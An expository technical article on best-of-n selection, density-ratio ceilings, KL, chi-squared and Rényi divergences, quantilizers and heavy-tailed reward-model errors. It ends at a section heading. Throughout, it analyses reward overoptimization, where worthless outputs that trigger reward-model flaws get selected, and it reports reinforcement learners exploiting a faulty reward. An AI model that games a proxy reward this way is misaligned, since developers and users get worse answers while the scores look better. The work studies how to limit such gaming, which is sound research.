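# Best-of-n selection as bounded reweighting when reward errors are heavy-tailed

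## Proxy scores, their errors and the meaning of a heavy tail

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's answers without retraining the model. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The method can compete with training. OpenAI reported that a best-of-64 version of WebGPT, its web-browsing question-answering model, outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because the best-of-64 version could browse many more websites.

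Best-of-n selection is vulnerable because its score is a proxy for something harder to measure. An answer can win because it is good or because the scoring model overrated it. With more answers to choose from, a large scoring error has more chances to decide the winner. The harm depends on how often very large errors occur and which kinds of answers have them.

### The base distribution and the score

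A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for a fixed prompt the model defines a probability distribution over outputs. The base distribution, π₀, is this distribution before any selection or training on the score.

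The score usually comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human judgments to predict which answers people prefer. OpenAI explains that people have to check carefully whether a response is helpful or a claim accurate, and that a reward model can predict their verdict with less effort. That prediction is the proxy score, U. It stands in for the true quality, V, which is what developers actually want. Sometimes V is concrete. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) deals largely with maths and programming tasks, where V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For open-ended advice, V is closer to an ideal verdict that nobody observes directly.

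The difference between the two is the error, X, so that

U = V + X.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) build their analysis in *Catastrophic Goodhart* on this split. Once U and V are on a common scale, the split always holds, because X is defined as the difference between them. Any substantive result therefore depends on what one assumes about X. The convenient assumption is that X and V are independent, meaning that the size of the error carries no information about the quality of the answer. Kwa and colleagues need independence for several of their theorems but concede that it seems not to hold in practice. For example, a long, confident, flattering answer may be both worse than a plain one and more likely to get an inflated score.

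### Selection and training as reweighting

Best-of-n leaves the model's weights alone, and reinforcement learning changes them, but both end with a new distribution π over the same outputs. The density ratio describes the change output by output:

w(y) = π(y) / π₀(y).

An output with ratio 3 is three times as likely under π as under π₀, and one with ratio 0 never occurs under π. The ratios average to 1 under π₀ because any probability some outputs gain must be lost by others. They also give the mean of any quantity under π. For example, the mean of V under π is the mean of w·V under π₀.

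Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs. A is an ordinary answer, B is a better one, and C is worthless but happens to trigger a flaw in the reward model.

| Output | π₀ | V | X | U | π | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.09 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.18 | 2 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0.10 | 10 |

Some procedure has shifted probability toward the higher scores. The mean proxy score rises from 1.16 to 1.88, but mean true quality stays at 1.08 because the loss from producing C more often cancels the gain from producing B more often. Anyone watching only the proxy score would report a large improvement. If C had been slightly more likely and A correspondingly less likely, true quality would have fallen while the proxy score rose. A fall in true quality as the proxy is optimized harder is called overoptimization.

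### Three measures of how far a distribution has moved

The proxy is most reliable on the kind of output the base model normally produces, which is a reason to limit how far π may move from π₀. Several distance measures are in use. They all summarize the density ratios but differ in how much weight they give to the largest ratios.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken under the new distribution:

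KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln w(y).

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. In the example, it is 0.72 × ln 0.8 + 0.18 × ln 2 + 0.10 × ln 10, or 0.19 nats. Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. OpenAI wrote that in settings such as summarization, its reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

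The chi-squared divergence is the average squared ratio under the base distribution, minus one:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(y) w(y)² − 1.

Here the terms are 0.90 × 0.64, 0.09 × 4 and 0.01 × 100. They sum to 1.936, which gives a divergence of 0.936. Output C has one percent of the base probability but contributes more than half of the sum.

The Rényi divergence is a family that contains KL as a member and chi-squared in disguise. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give the general formula for an order α, which in terms of the density ratio reads

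D_α(π‖π₀) = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ π₀(y) w(y)^α.

As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes KL. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), which is 0.66 in the example. As α goes to infinity, the largest ratio dominates and the divergence becomes the logarithm of that ratio, here ln 10, or 2.30. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the divergence never decreases as the order rises, so a cap on a high order also caps every lower one. A cap on KL does not cap the higher orders.

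The Rényi divergence is the same at every order in one case, when a procedure only discards the outputs outside some set. If that set has base probability 0.1, every remaining output has ratio 10 and the divergence is 2.30. The three-output example has the same largest ratio, but its KL is about twelve times smaller because the output with that ratio has only a tenth of the new probability.

To see why this matters, suppose C is a hundred times rarer, with base probability 0.0001, and B gets the probability this frees. Suppose also that the new distribution raises C to 0.01 and shrinks A and B in proportion. The largest ratio is now 100 instead of 10. Chi-squared barely changes, from 0.94 to 0.98, but KL drops from 0.19 to 0.04. If the score of C is also ten times higher, at 80, then C adds as much to the new mean score as before (0.01 × 80 against 0.10 × 8), with about a fifth of the KL.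 Shifting probability to rarer outputs with more extreme scores can therefore achieve the same gain in mean score with less KL, provided that scores grow fast enough as outputs get rarer. Whether they do depends on the tail of the score distribution.

### What makes a tail heavy

The upper tail of the error is the probability P(X > x) for large x. Kwa and colleagues use the standard definition: X is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

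e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail eventually decays more slowly than any exponential, however slowly that exponential decays. Otherwise, it is light-tailed.

The exponential is the right dividing line between light and heavy tails here because KL divergence contains a logarithm. Raising an output from a tiny base probability q to a small probability a adds roughly a · ln(a/q) nats of KL divergence, an approximation that Kwa and colleagues also use. If a score of x has probability around e^(−x), then ln(1/q) grows in proportion to the score. Under a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than the score, so the gain in expected score per nat increases as x grows.

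Five distributions cover most of the cases that matter. Gui and colleagues sort tails by how steeply the logarithm of the density falls at an error of size t. For a Gaussian error, the slope grows in proportion to t. For a Laplace error, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of its center, the slope is constant. This is the borderline case, and it counts as light-tailed. For the other three, the slope shrinks to zero as t grows, roughly like 1/√t for a Weibull tail with exponent ½, like (ln t)/t for a log-normal tail, and like 1/t for a Pareto tail, which decays as a power of t.

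| Error distribution | P(X > x), x in scale units | x = 10 | x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | roughly e^(−x²/2) / (2.5x) | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| Laplace | ½ e^(−x) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ |
| Weibull, exponent ½ | e^(−√x) | 0.042 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Log-normal | P(Z > ln x), Z standard normal | 0.011 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 1/x² | 0.010 | 10⁻⁶ |

Errors above ten units are already far rarer under a light tail than under a heavy one. Among the three heavy tails, the order at ten units is the reverse of the order at a thousand. The Weibull error exceeds 10 four times as often as the Pareto error, but exceeds 1,000 tens of millions of times less often. Heaviness describes how slowly a tail eventually decays, which doesn't determine how common moderately large errors are. Those errors may matter most for a procedure that draws only a few dozen outputs.

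*Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) compares 10,000 draws from a Gaussian with 10,000 from a heavy-tailed Lomax distribution, which is a Pareto shifted to start at zero. The Gaussian draws covered a range of less than 10, while the Lomax sample contained values around 400. When the sum of two independent draws from the same heavy-tailed distribution is very large, one draw is probably extreme and the other ordinary, whereas two Gaussian draws would tend to contribute similar amounts.

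Papers classify tails differently. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "sub-Weibull" variables, whose tails lie below a constant times e^(−(x/K)^θ) for some scale K. A θ of 2 corresponds to Gaussian-like tails, 1 to exponential ones, and anything below 1 allows heavy ones. Pareto tails are too heavy for any θ, so guarantees for this family don't cover them. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses the tail index of extreme-value theory, which is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for tails with a hard upper limit. The index is also zero for log-normal tails and for Weibull tails with θ below 1, so an index near zero doesn't rule out a tail that is heavy by the definition above.

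### A finite set of outputs has a highest score

Strictly speaking, no reward model applied to a language model with a length limit has a heavy-tailed score. The number of possible outputs is finite, so there is a highest score, and the probability of exceeding it is zero. If replies are very short, the highest-scoring output can be found by scoring them all. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranks every token in the vocabulary (about 256,000 for Gemma models and 128,000 for Llama 3) by its score as a reply to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word.

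For longer outputs the limit exists but has little practical meaning. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible token sequences in their setting at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰. Their working convention is to count a score or an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. "Heavy-tailed" then describes the stretch of scores that sampling can reach, and that stretch depends on how many samples one draws. A hundred draws mostly probe the top one percent of the base distribution; a million draws go ten thousand times deeper, where the curve may have a different shape. (In samples from two open reward models, Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails.)

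The scale of the score also affects how heavy its tail appears. Many scores lie between 0 and 1 by construction, so *Best-of-Tails* (2026) models the reciprocal of the gap between the score and 1 as a Pareto variable. The heavy tail therefore belongs to the transformed score. Zhou found that a toxicity classifier's probabilities gave tail indices of about 0.9 to 1.2, which suggested a very heavy tail. After the probabilities were converted to log-odds, the best-fitting indices lay between 0 and −0.2, although the outputs and their order were the same. Such a change of scale affects any rule that uses the numerical value of the score, but not best-of-n, because it uses only the order.

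### A smooth tail and a small group of absurd scores

Very large errors can come about in two ways, and robust statistics, the study of estimation from data with outliers, has a separate model for each. Prasad, Balakrishnan and Ravikumar (2019), in *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation*, set them side by side. In the heavy-tailed model the data come from one distribution whose tail happens to be thick. In the contamination model, due to Peter Huber, most of the data come from a well-behaved distribution P and a small share ε from an arbitrary distribution Q:

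(1 − ε) P + ε Q.

In the first picture, a reward model makes ordinary misjudgments that are occasionally very large, with errors of 20, 50 and 100 units each rarer than the last. In the second, the model has a specific defect that gives a small family of outputs, perhaps those that repeat a certain phrase or contain a certain malformed string, absurdly high scores, far above those of all other outputs.

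The formal definition of a heavy tail does not cover the second case. If errors are Gaussian except for a group of outputs that share one fixed, enormous error, the distribution is still light-tailed, because the definition depends only on the limit beyond that value. Yet if one output in 10,000 has an error of a million, the group alone adds 100 to the mean error.

An isolated group of outputs with huge errors is also harder to detect in advance than a smooth heavy tail. A smooth tail is visible in a sample of moderate size, because errors somewhat smaller than the worst ones are already more frequent than under a Gaussian. An isolated group is invisible until the sample includes one of its members, and a sample of 1,000 outputs will miss a group that makes up one in 10,000 about nine times in ten. The group's members may also share a cause, and therefore a similar level of quality. If errors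 are independent of quality, an output with a huge error is on average as good as any other, but outputs that all trigger the same defect may all be terrible.

The two models overlap. Prasad and colleagues show that any heavy-tailed distribution with finite variance can be split into a well-behaved part, within some radius of the mean, and a contaminating remainder outside it. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) proves that any estimator robust to outliers placed by an adversary is also robust to heavy-tailed ones, so adversarial outliers are the harder case, at least for estimation. Selection is a different task, because a statistician estimating the mean can discard extreme points, while a rule that returns the highest-scoring output returns one of them whenever the sample contains one.

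## Computing what best-of-n does to the base distribution

Best-of-n has only n chances to draw an output with an extreme score. We can express this limit as an exact formula for the density ratio by using each output's score rank instead of its score.

### From n uniform ranks to a density ratio

The score rank u of an output is the share of π₀ that scores no higher. An output with rank 0.9 scores at least as high as 90 percent of the base model's outputs for the same prompt. Suppose for now that scores are continuous, so that two draws never tie. Then 30 percent of base outputs have a rank of at most 0.3, and likewise for every other value, so the rank of a random base output is uniform between 0 and 1.

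Drawing n outputs therefore amounts to drawing n independent uniform numbers, and best-of-n returns the output with the largest. The largest is at most u only if all n of them are, so

P(highest rank ≤ u) = u × u × … × u = uⁿ.

The derivative of uⁿ is the density of the winning rank. Ranks under π₀ have density 1 everywhere, so the same expression is the density ratio:

w(u) = n·u^(n−1).

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives the density this way. A counting argument gives the same result. Any of the n draws can be the winner, and the other n − 1 all rank below it with probability u^(n−1).

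| Score rank | Ratio, n = 4 | Ratio, n = 64 | Ratio, n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻³⁰⁵ |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.084 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 34 | 0.035 |
| 0.999 | 4.0 | 60 | 368 |
| 1 | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |

With four draws, the top 37 percent of outputs by score become more likely. With 64, only the top 6.4 percent do, and an output of median score is almost never selected.

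The density also gives the mean of any quantity under best-of-n. If s(u) is the score at rank u, the mean proxy score is

∫₀¹ s(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

*Whether or Where?* gives mean true quality as the same integral with s(u) replaced by the calibration curve Q(u), the mean true quality of outputs at score rank u. The mean proxy score can only rise with n because s(u) always increases with u, but Q(u) need not keep increasing at the highest ranks.

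If the quantity is the rank itself, the integral is n/(n+1), which is the chance that the best-of-n output outscores one fresh draw from the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* by imagining n + 1 draws, n for best-of-n and one for the base model, each equally likely to have the highest score. Best-of-64 therefore wins 98.5 percent of such comparisons, even if the scores are pure noise, because the same proxy score selects the output and decides the winner.

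### A ceiling of n at any scale of scores

Since u is at most 1, the ratio n·u^(n−1) is at most n. The ratio depends on the scores only through their order, so no strictly increasing transformation of the scores can change it. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this to argue against judging a reward model by its mean squared error, because multiplying the scores by a positive constant changes that error but not which output best-of-n selects. They prefer to measure how often the reward model puts two outputs in the wrong order.

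An error can still do harm by changing an output's rank. A worthless answer that would rank at 0.2 without error would almost never be selected from 64 draws, but an error that lifts it to the top makes it 64 times as likely as under π₀. An error of fifty million has the same effect as an error of fifty if both put the output at the same rank.

In *BOND*, a method for training a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) interpret this reweighting as exponential tilting, the weighting that KL-penalized training aims for, with the logarithm of the rank in place of the score. The density ratio equals n·exp((n−1) ln u). The log rank is −4.6 at rank 0.01, −0.69 at the median, −0.01 at rank 0.99, and never above 0, so it heavily penalizes poor outputs and hardly distinguishes among the best ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes log rank harder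 to exploit than the raw score.

They also observe that best-of-n selection from a best-of-n distribution is the same as best-of-n² from the original one. By the same reasoning, ten successive rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-1,024. If training is exact, a developer who repeatedly trains a model to reproduce its own best-of-2 outputs doubles the ceiling relative to the original model with each round. The ceiling can therefore become large even though each selection compares only two outputs.

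### KL, chi-squared and Rényi divergence

For the KL divergence, the log ratio splits into ln n + (n−1) ln u. The mean of ln u under the new distribution is

∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) ln u du = −1/n,

and therefore

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution is almost one nat less than ln n, which OpenAI notes would be a natural guess because best-of-n roughly keeps the top 1/n of the distribution. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of n, best-of-n needs about 60,000 draws to reach the 10 nats that OpenAI's reinforcement learning could typically reach before the true objective fell.

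The chi-squared divergence needs the average squared ratio under π₀:

χ² = ∫₀¹ n²·u^(2n−2) du − 1 = n²/(2n−1) − 1 = (n−1)²/(2n−1).

This is close to n/2, so it doubles when n doubles. The same integral with a general power α gives the Rényi divergence of order α:

D_α = (1/(α−1)) · ln( n^α / (α(n−1) + 1) ).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists these three formulas and several others. One of the others gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For best-of-n, it is n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)).

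| n | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 | Log of largest ratio | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.39 | 1.29 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.11 | 2.77 | 7.26 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.47 | 4.16 | 31.3 | 0.92 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 6.24 | 6.93 | 511 | 0.99 |

In every row, KL and the log of the largest ratio are less than one nat apart, and the Rényi divergences of all orders above 1 lie between them. Such a small gap is unusual, because a cap on KL does not in general cap the largest ratio. A distribution with a KL of 3.17 nats from the base could make some output a million times as likely, but best-of-64, which has that KL, makes no output more than 64 times as likely.

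There is no such limit on how much *less* likely an output can become. Mroueh also gives the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, n − 1 − ln n, which is 58.8 nats at n = 64. It is large because the ordinary outputs that make up most of π₀ have become nearly impossible. Best-of-n therefore stays close to the base distribution only in the sense that it limits how much more likely any output can become.

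### Why the KL formula is an upper bound

Many papers used ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. OpenAI stated that the formula requires a distribution with no point masses, meaning that no single output has positive probability. A language model with a length limit doesn't meet this condition, because every output it can produce has positive probability. Beirami and colleagues analyzed the discrete case and found that the formula is only an upper bound.

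A discrete output y occupies an interval of ranks instead of a point. The interval starts at a, the share of π₀ that scores strictly lower, and ends at b = a + π₀(y). Best-of-n returns y when the largest of n uniform numbers falls in the interval, which has probability bⁿ − aⁿ. The density ratio is therefore

w(y) = (bⁿ − aⁿ) / (b − a).

This ratio is the average of n·v^(n−1) over the interval from a to b, so it cannot exceed n. KL is the average of w ln w under π₀, and w ln w is convex in w, so replacing the continuous ratio with its average over each interval can lower the KL but not raise it. The same argument covers chi-squared because squaring is also convex. If the rule picks at random among tied draws, outputs with equal scores share one interval and one ratio, so the argument covers ties too.

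In the first section's example, outputs A, B and C had base probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and C was worthless but had the highest score. Best-of-10 returns C with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 0.096, B with probability 0.99¹⁰ − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.556, and A with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. The ratios of these to the base probabilities are 9.6 for C, 6.2 for B and 0.39 for A. Mean true quality rises from 1.08 to 1.46, and the mean proxy score rises from 1.16 to 2.23. The KL divergence from the base distribution is 0.90 nats, while the formula gives 1.40.

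The gap can be much larger. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely outputs, scored 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The exact KL is ln 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ), where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. It never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit and gives 3.17 nats at n = 64. The exact KL levels off because further draws barely change the distribution once the better output is almost certain.

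How much this matters in practice depends on how often the model repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap between formula and true KL is at most

2n(n−1) · Σ π₀(y)²,

where the sum is the probability that two independent draws are identical. With 64 draws and a one-in-a-million chance that two draws coincide, the gap is below 0.01 nats. For essays and long programs the formula is as good as exact. In the other direction, if the highest-scoring output has base probability ε, the gap eventually grows like ln(nε). For prompts with short, predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", they found the formula loose with only about 20 draws from a Gemma 9B model.

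The true KL can also rise in steps. One constructed example has 200 possible outputs, and the three best have base probabilities of 10⁻¹, 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵. The KL levels off once the first is regularly selected, rises again around n = 1,000 when the second starts to appear, and rises once more around n = 100,000. A rare group of outputs with extremely high scores would have the same effect.

For cases where the formula is loose, Beirami and colleagues offer an estimator that needs only the base probability ε of the output that best-of-n returned, which a language model can compute. With m = (1−ε)ⁿ, the estimate is

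m·[ln n + (n−1) ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + (1−m)·ln((1−m)/ε).

The expression treats the returned output as a block that fills the top ε of the ranks, with a continuous distribution below it. Users average its value over repeated runs to estimate the KL. This value never exceeds the old formula's and approaches it as ε goes to zero. For the two-output model with n = 4, the true KL is 0.46 nats, the estimator gives 0.50 and the old formula gives 0.64. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the expression's average is never below the true KL. They have not proved this, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests turned up no exception. The estimate can vary a lot from run to run when a rare, high-scoring output appears in only some samples.

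Mroueh proves the upper bound with a different argument that covers more cases. Let E be an exponential random variable with mean 1. There is an increasing function T such that T(E) has exactly the distribution of base scores. Because T preserves order, applying it to the largest of n independent copies of E gives the distribution of best-of-n scores. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. So the divergence between the best-of-n and base score distributions is at most the divergence between the largest of n exponentials and a single one, which is ln n − (n−1)/n.

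The second step goes from scores back to outputs. Best-of-n leaves the relative probabilities of outputs with the same score unchanged, so the same random rule turns scores into outputs for both the base and best-of-n distributions, and the inequality applies again. The argument works even if there are infinitely many outputs or some share a score. It also holds for many divergences besides KL, which is how Mroueh obtains the whole list of formulas as upper bounds. The KL bound is exact if there are infinitely many outputs, each has its own score, and the cumulative distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing, because T is then invertible and loses no information.

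### Any choice among n draws has the same ceiling

The ceiling n does not depend on picking the maximum. Suppose a rule looks at n independent draws Y₁, …, Yₙ from π₀ and returns one of them, on any grounds at all: scores, length, a coin toss or malice. Let A be any set of outputs. The returned output can lie in A only if at least one of the draws does, so

P(returned output in A) ≤ P(Y₁ in A) + … + P(Yₙ in A) = n·π₀(A).

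When A is a single output y, the bound becomes w(y) ≤ n. Even a rule that returns the worst of n draws satisfies it, because its ratio is n·(1−u)^(n−1), which is at most n.

Best-of-n has a ceiling on reweighting because it draws a fixed number of samples, and it is unaffected by the scale of the scores because it takes the maximum. Choosing among the n draws with probability proportional to the exponential of the score would keep the ceiling, but the choice would then depend on the size of the scores.

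The proof assumes that n is fixed in advance. For procedures that keep drawing until an output passes a threshold, such as the "rewind-and-repeat" procedure that Beirami and colleagues analyze, the *expected* number of draws takes the place of n. The expected number of draws that land in A is the expected total number of draws times π₀(A), and the probability that the returned output lies in A is at most that number. If a share q of base outputs passes the threshold, the expected number of draws is 1/q, and the procedure returns each passing output with 1/q times its base probability.

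### What the ceiling guarantees

A bound on the density ratio lets us use facts about the base distribution to bound probabilities under the selected one, an argument called a change of measure. For example, if a fault appears in a share p of base outputs, the selected output has the fault with probability at most np. The exact limit is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, the chance that at least one of the n draws has the fault. For a fault in one of every 10,000 base outputs, this limit is 0.64 percent with 64 draws and almost 10 percent with 1,024. When n exceeds 1/p, the np bound is uninformative because it is greater than 1.

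For a cost c(y) that is never negative, the mean under the selected distribution is the base mean of w·c, and since w ≤ n,

mean cost after selection ≤ n × mean cost under π₀.

Under best-of-n selection, the mean absolute error E|X| is at most n times its value under the base distribution. The proof requires only that the base value be finite, so the error can be heavy-tailed and can depend on quality.

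Using the squared error instead gives a second limit. The mean of X² also rises at most n-fold, and a mean absolute value is never larger than the root of the mean square. Hence

mean |X| after selection ≤ √n × (base root-mean-square error).

For best-of-n itself, using the chi-squared divergence lowers the factor slightly. The average squared ratio is n²/(2n−1), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a factor of n/√(2n−1). At n = 64, this is 5.7 instead of 8.

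Which limit is tighter depends on the tail. For Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, the mean absolute error is 0.8, so with 64 draws the n-fold limit is 51 and the √n limit is 8. If instead one output in 10,000 has an error of a million and the rest have none, the base mean is 100 and the root mean square is 10,000, so the n-fold limit is 6,400 and the √n limit is 80,000. If the faulty outputs also have the highest scores, the actual mean error under best-of-64 is 6,380, so the n-fold limit is nearly exact in the most worrying case. For a Pareto tail with exponent 2, the mean square is infinite and only the n-fold limit is useful. If the exponent is 1 or lower, the mean is also infinite, and only the limit on event probabilities still applies.

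Sriraman and Block apply the same step to the order of outputs instead of the size of errors. Suppose the reward model misorders a share e of random pairs of base outputs, where a pair counts as half an error if only one of the proxy and true rewards is tied. If one output in the pair comes from best-of-n, the share is at most n·e. Best-of-64 beats a random base output on the proxy score 98.5 percent of the time, so if e is 0.002, it must be truly better in at least 85.7 percent of comparisons. If e is 0.02, the bound gives no guarantee. The bound holds even if errors on rare outputs are extremely large, but it is useful only if the reward model makes very few ordering mistakes.

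### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had earlier designed a selection rule with such a ceiling, called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as an alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by the utility function and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If the base distribution describes what a human would be likely to do, the chosen action is both good by the utility function and not too strange.

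*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact definition of a quantilizer. Every action above the cutoff gets its base probability divided by q, every action below it gets zero, and an action that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability, so the density ratio never exceeds 1/q. A quantilizer with q = 1 imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it approaches choosing the best action that the base distribution ever produces.

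In the continuous case, a quantilizer only discards outputs, so its Rényi divergence is ln(1/q) at every order, including KL. Its chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1, and its mean rank is 1 − q/2. The following comparison with best-of-64 uses two quantilizers, one with the same ceiling and one with the same mean rank.

| Rule | Largest ratio | Mean rank | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
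| Best-of-64 | 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 | 31.3 |
| Top 1/64 | 64 | 0.992 | 4.16 | 63 |
| Top 2/65 | 32.5 | 0.985 | 3.48 | 31.5 |

The quantilizer does better if the aim is to limit the largest ratio. It reaches the same mean rank as best-of-64 with about half the ceiling. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* restates a result of Taylor's that, for a given ceiling, no rule has a higher mean score than the quantilizer. A rule with a limited ratio gains most by giving the full ratio to the highest-scoring outputs and working downward until the probability runs out, and best-of-n puts some of its probability below that point. Best-of-n does better on KL, with 3.17 nats for best-of-64 against 3.48 for the quantilizer at the same mean rank. Beirami and colleagues likewise found that best-of-n has a better trade-off between KL and win rate than rewind-and-repeat, which is a quantilizer whose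 cutoff is a fixed score. They add that rewind-and-repeat raises the score more for a given amount of computation. In the table, it would need 32.5 draws on average to match the mean rank of best-of-64.

Using a quantilizer requires knowing where the top fraction begins, which is usually unknown. Sriraman and Block avoid this problem by drawing N outputs and returning a random one from the top N/M (rounded up). With 6,400 draws and M = 64, the rule returns one of the best 100. The ratio of an output's selection probability to its base probability is at most M for any N. Extra draws therefore locate the cutoff more precisely without raising the bound, whereas in best-of-n the bound equals the number of draws.

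Taylor's cost guarantee follows from the same change of measure. In MIRI's examples, sampling from the top 10 percent has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and sampling from the top 1 percent at most 100 times. Taylor also showed that no better guarantee is possible against a worst-case cost, because an adversary can place the whole cost on the output with the highest ratio. For best-of-n, the ratio is highest at the very top of the ranking, which is where a reward model will put outputs it overrates.

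The guarantee requires that the cost never be negative. Without that condition, a small *average* error under π₀ is not enough, because underrated outputs may offset a few hugely overrated ones in the average, and selection favors the overrated ones. Carey shows that if errors are unlimited in both directions, no guarantee holds except for a rule that leaves the base distribution unchanged. Limiting how far outputs can be underrated restores a guarantee. Suppose no output is underrated by more than c, so that the error X satisfies X + c ≥ 0, and let k be the mean error under π₀. Then quantilizing raises the mean of X + c by at most a factor of 1/q, so the quantilizer's mean error is at most k/q + (1−q)c/q. The same steps give a bound of nk + (n−1)c for best-of-n.

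Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with a faulty reward, training networks to imitate the top fraction of human demonstrations. The quantilizers beat conventional reinforcement learning on true performance in all three, because the reinforcement learners exploited the faulty reward. The results against plain imitation were mixed. Sampling from the top 1 percent did substantially better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizing did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the conditions of the guarantee. The guarantee limits losses relative to the base distribution but doesn't ensure an improvement on it. A trained network also only approximates the quantilizer in the theorem.

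MIRI identifies repeated decisions as a weakness of quantilizers. Best-of-n has the same weakness when a system selects at every step of a long task, because the ratio for a whole sequence of actions is the product of the ratios at each step. Best-of-4 at each of ten steps requires 40 draws in total, but it can make a particular sequence up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under the base model.

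## Computing exponential and chi-squared weights, and the proxy gain each allows

For a given n, best-of-n sets the density ratio by score rank alone. Exponential tilting and chi-squared weights come from an optimization that also depends on the size of each score.

### From a penalty to a weight

Suppose a developer wants the distribution π that maximizes the mean proxy score minus β times the KL divergence from π₀. Let Z be the mean of exp(U/β) under π₀, and let π_β be the distribution with density ratio

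w(y) = exp(U(y)/β) / Z.

Writing out the logarithms shows that every distribution π satisfies

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β·KL(π‖π_β).

On the right-hand side, only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π_β is the optimum. This is exponential tilting. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and steeper weights. (Mroueh gives the same solution but uses β for the inverse of this quantity.)

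For the second weighting, the developer subtracts β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the convention of Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Apart from a constant, the objective is the base mean of wU − (β/2)w². The ratios must average to 1 and cannot be negative. With a multiplier t to enforce the average, each output contributes

w·(U − t) − (β/2)·w²,

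a parabola in w that peaks at (U − t)/β. For an output scoring below t the peak lies at a negative ratio, so the best permitted ratio is zero. The chi-squared weights are therefore

w(y) = max(U(y) − t, 0) / β,

where t takes the value that makes the base mean of max(U − t, 0) equal to β.

In the earlier example, outputs A, B and C have base probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and scores 1, 2 and 8. At β = 1.16, the cut-off t is 0 and the ratios are 0.86, 1.7 and 6.9. At β = 0.16, the cut-off rises to 1. The ordinary answer A drops to probability zero, B gets a ratio of 6.25, and the worthless C gets a ratio of 43.75, which gives it 44 percent of the new distribution.

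Zhang and colleagues solve the same problem with a budget on the Rényi divergence of any order α above 1. The weight is then proportional to max(U − t, 0) raised to the power 1/(α − 1). Order 2 gives the linear weights above, order 3 gives a square root and order 4 a cube root. As α goes to infinity, the power goes to zero, every output above the cut-off gets the same weight, and the rule becomes a quantilizer. The formula does not apply if the budget is at least ln(1/m), where m is the total base probability of the highest-scoring outputs, because the optimum then returns only those outputs. For C, this requires a budget of at least 4.6 nats.

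### A cut-off for low scores and a straight line for high ones
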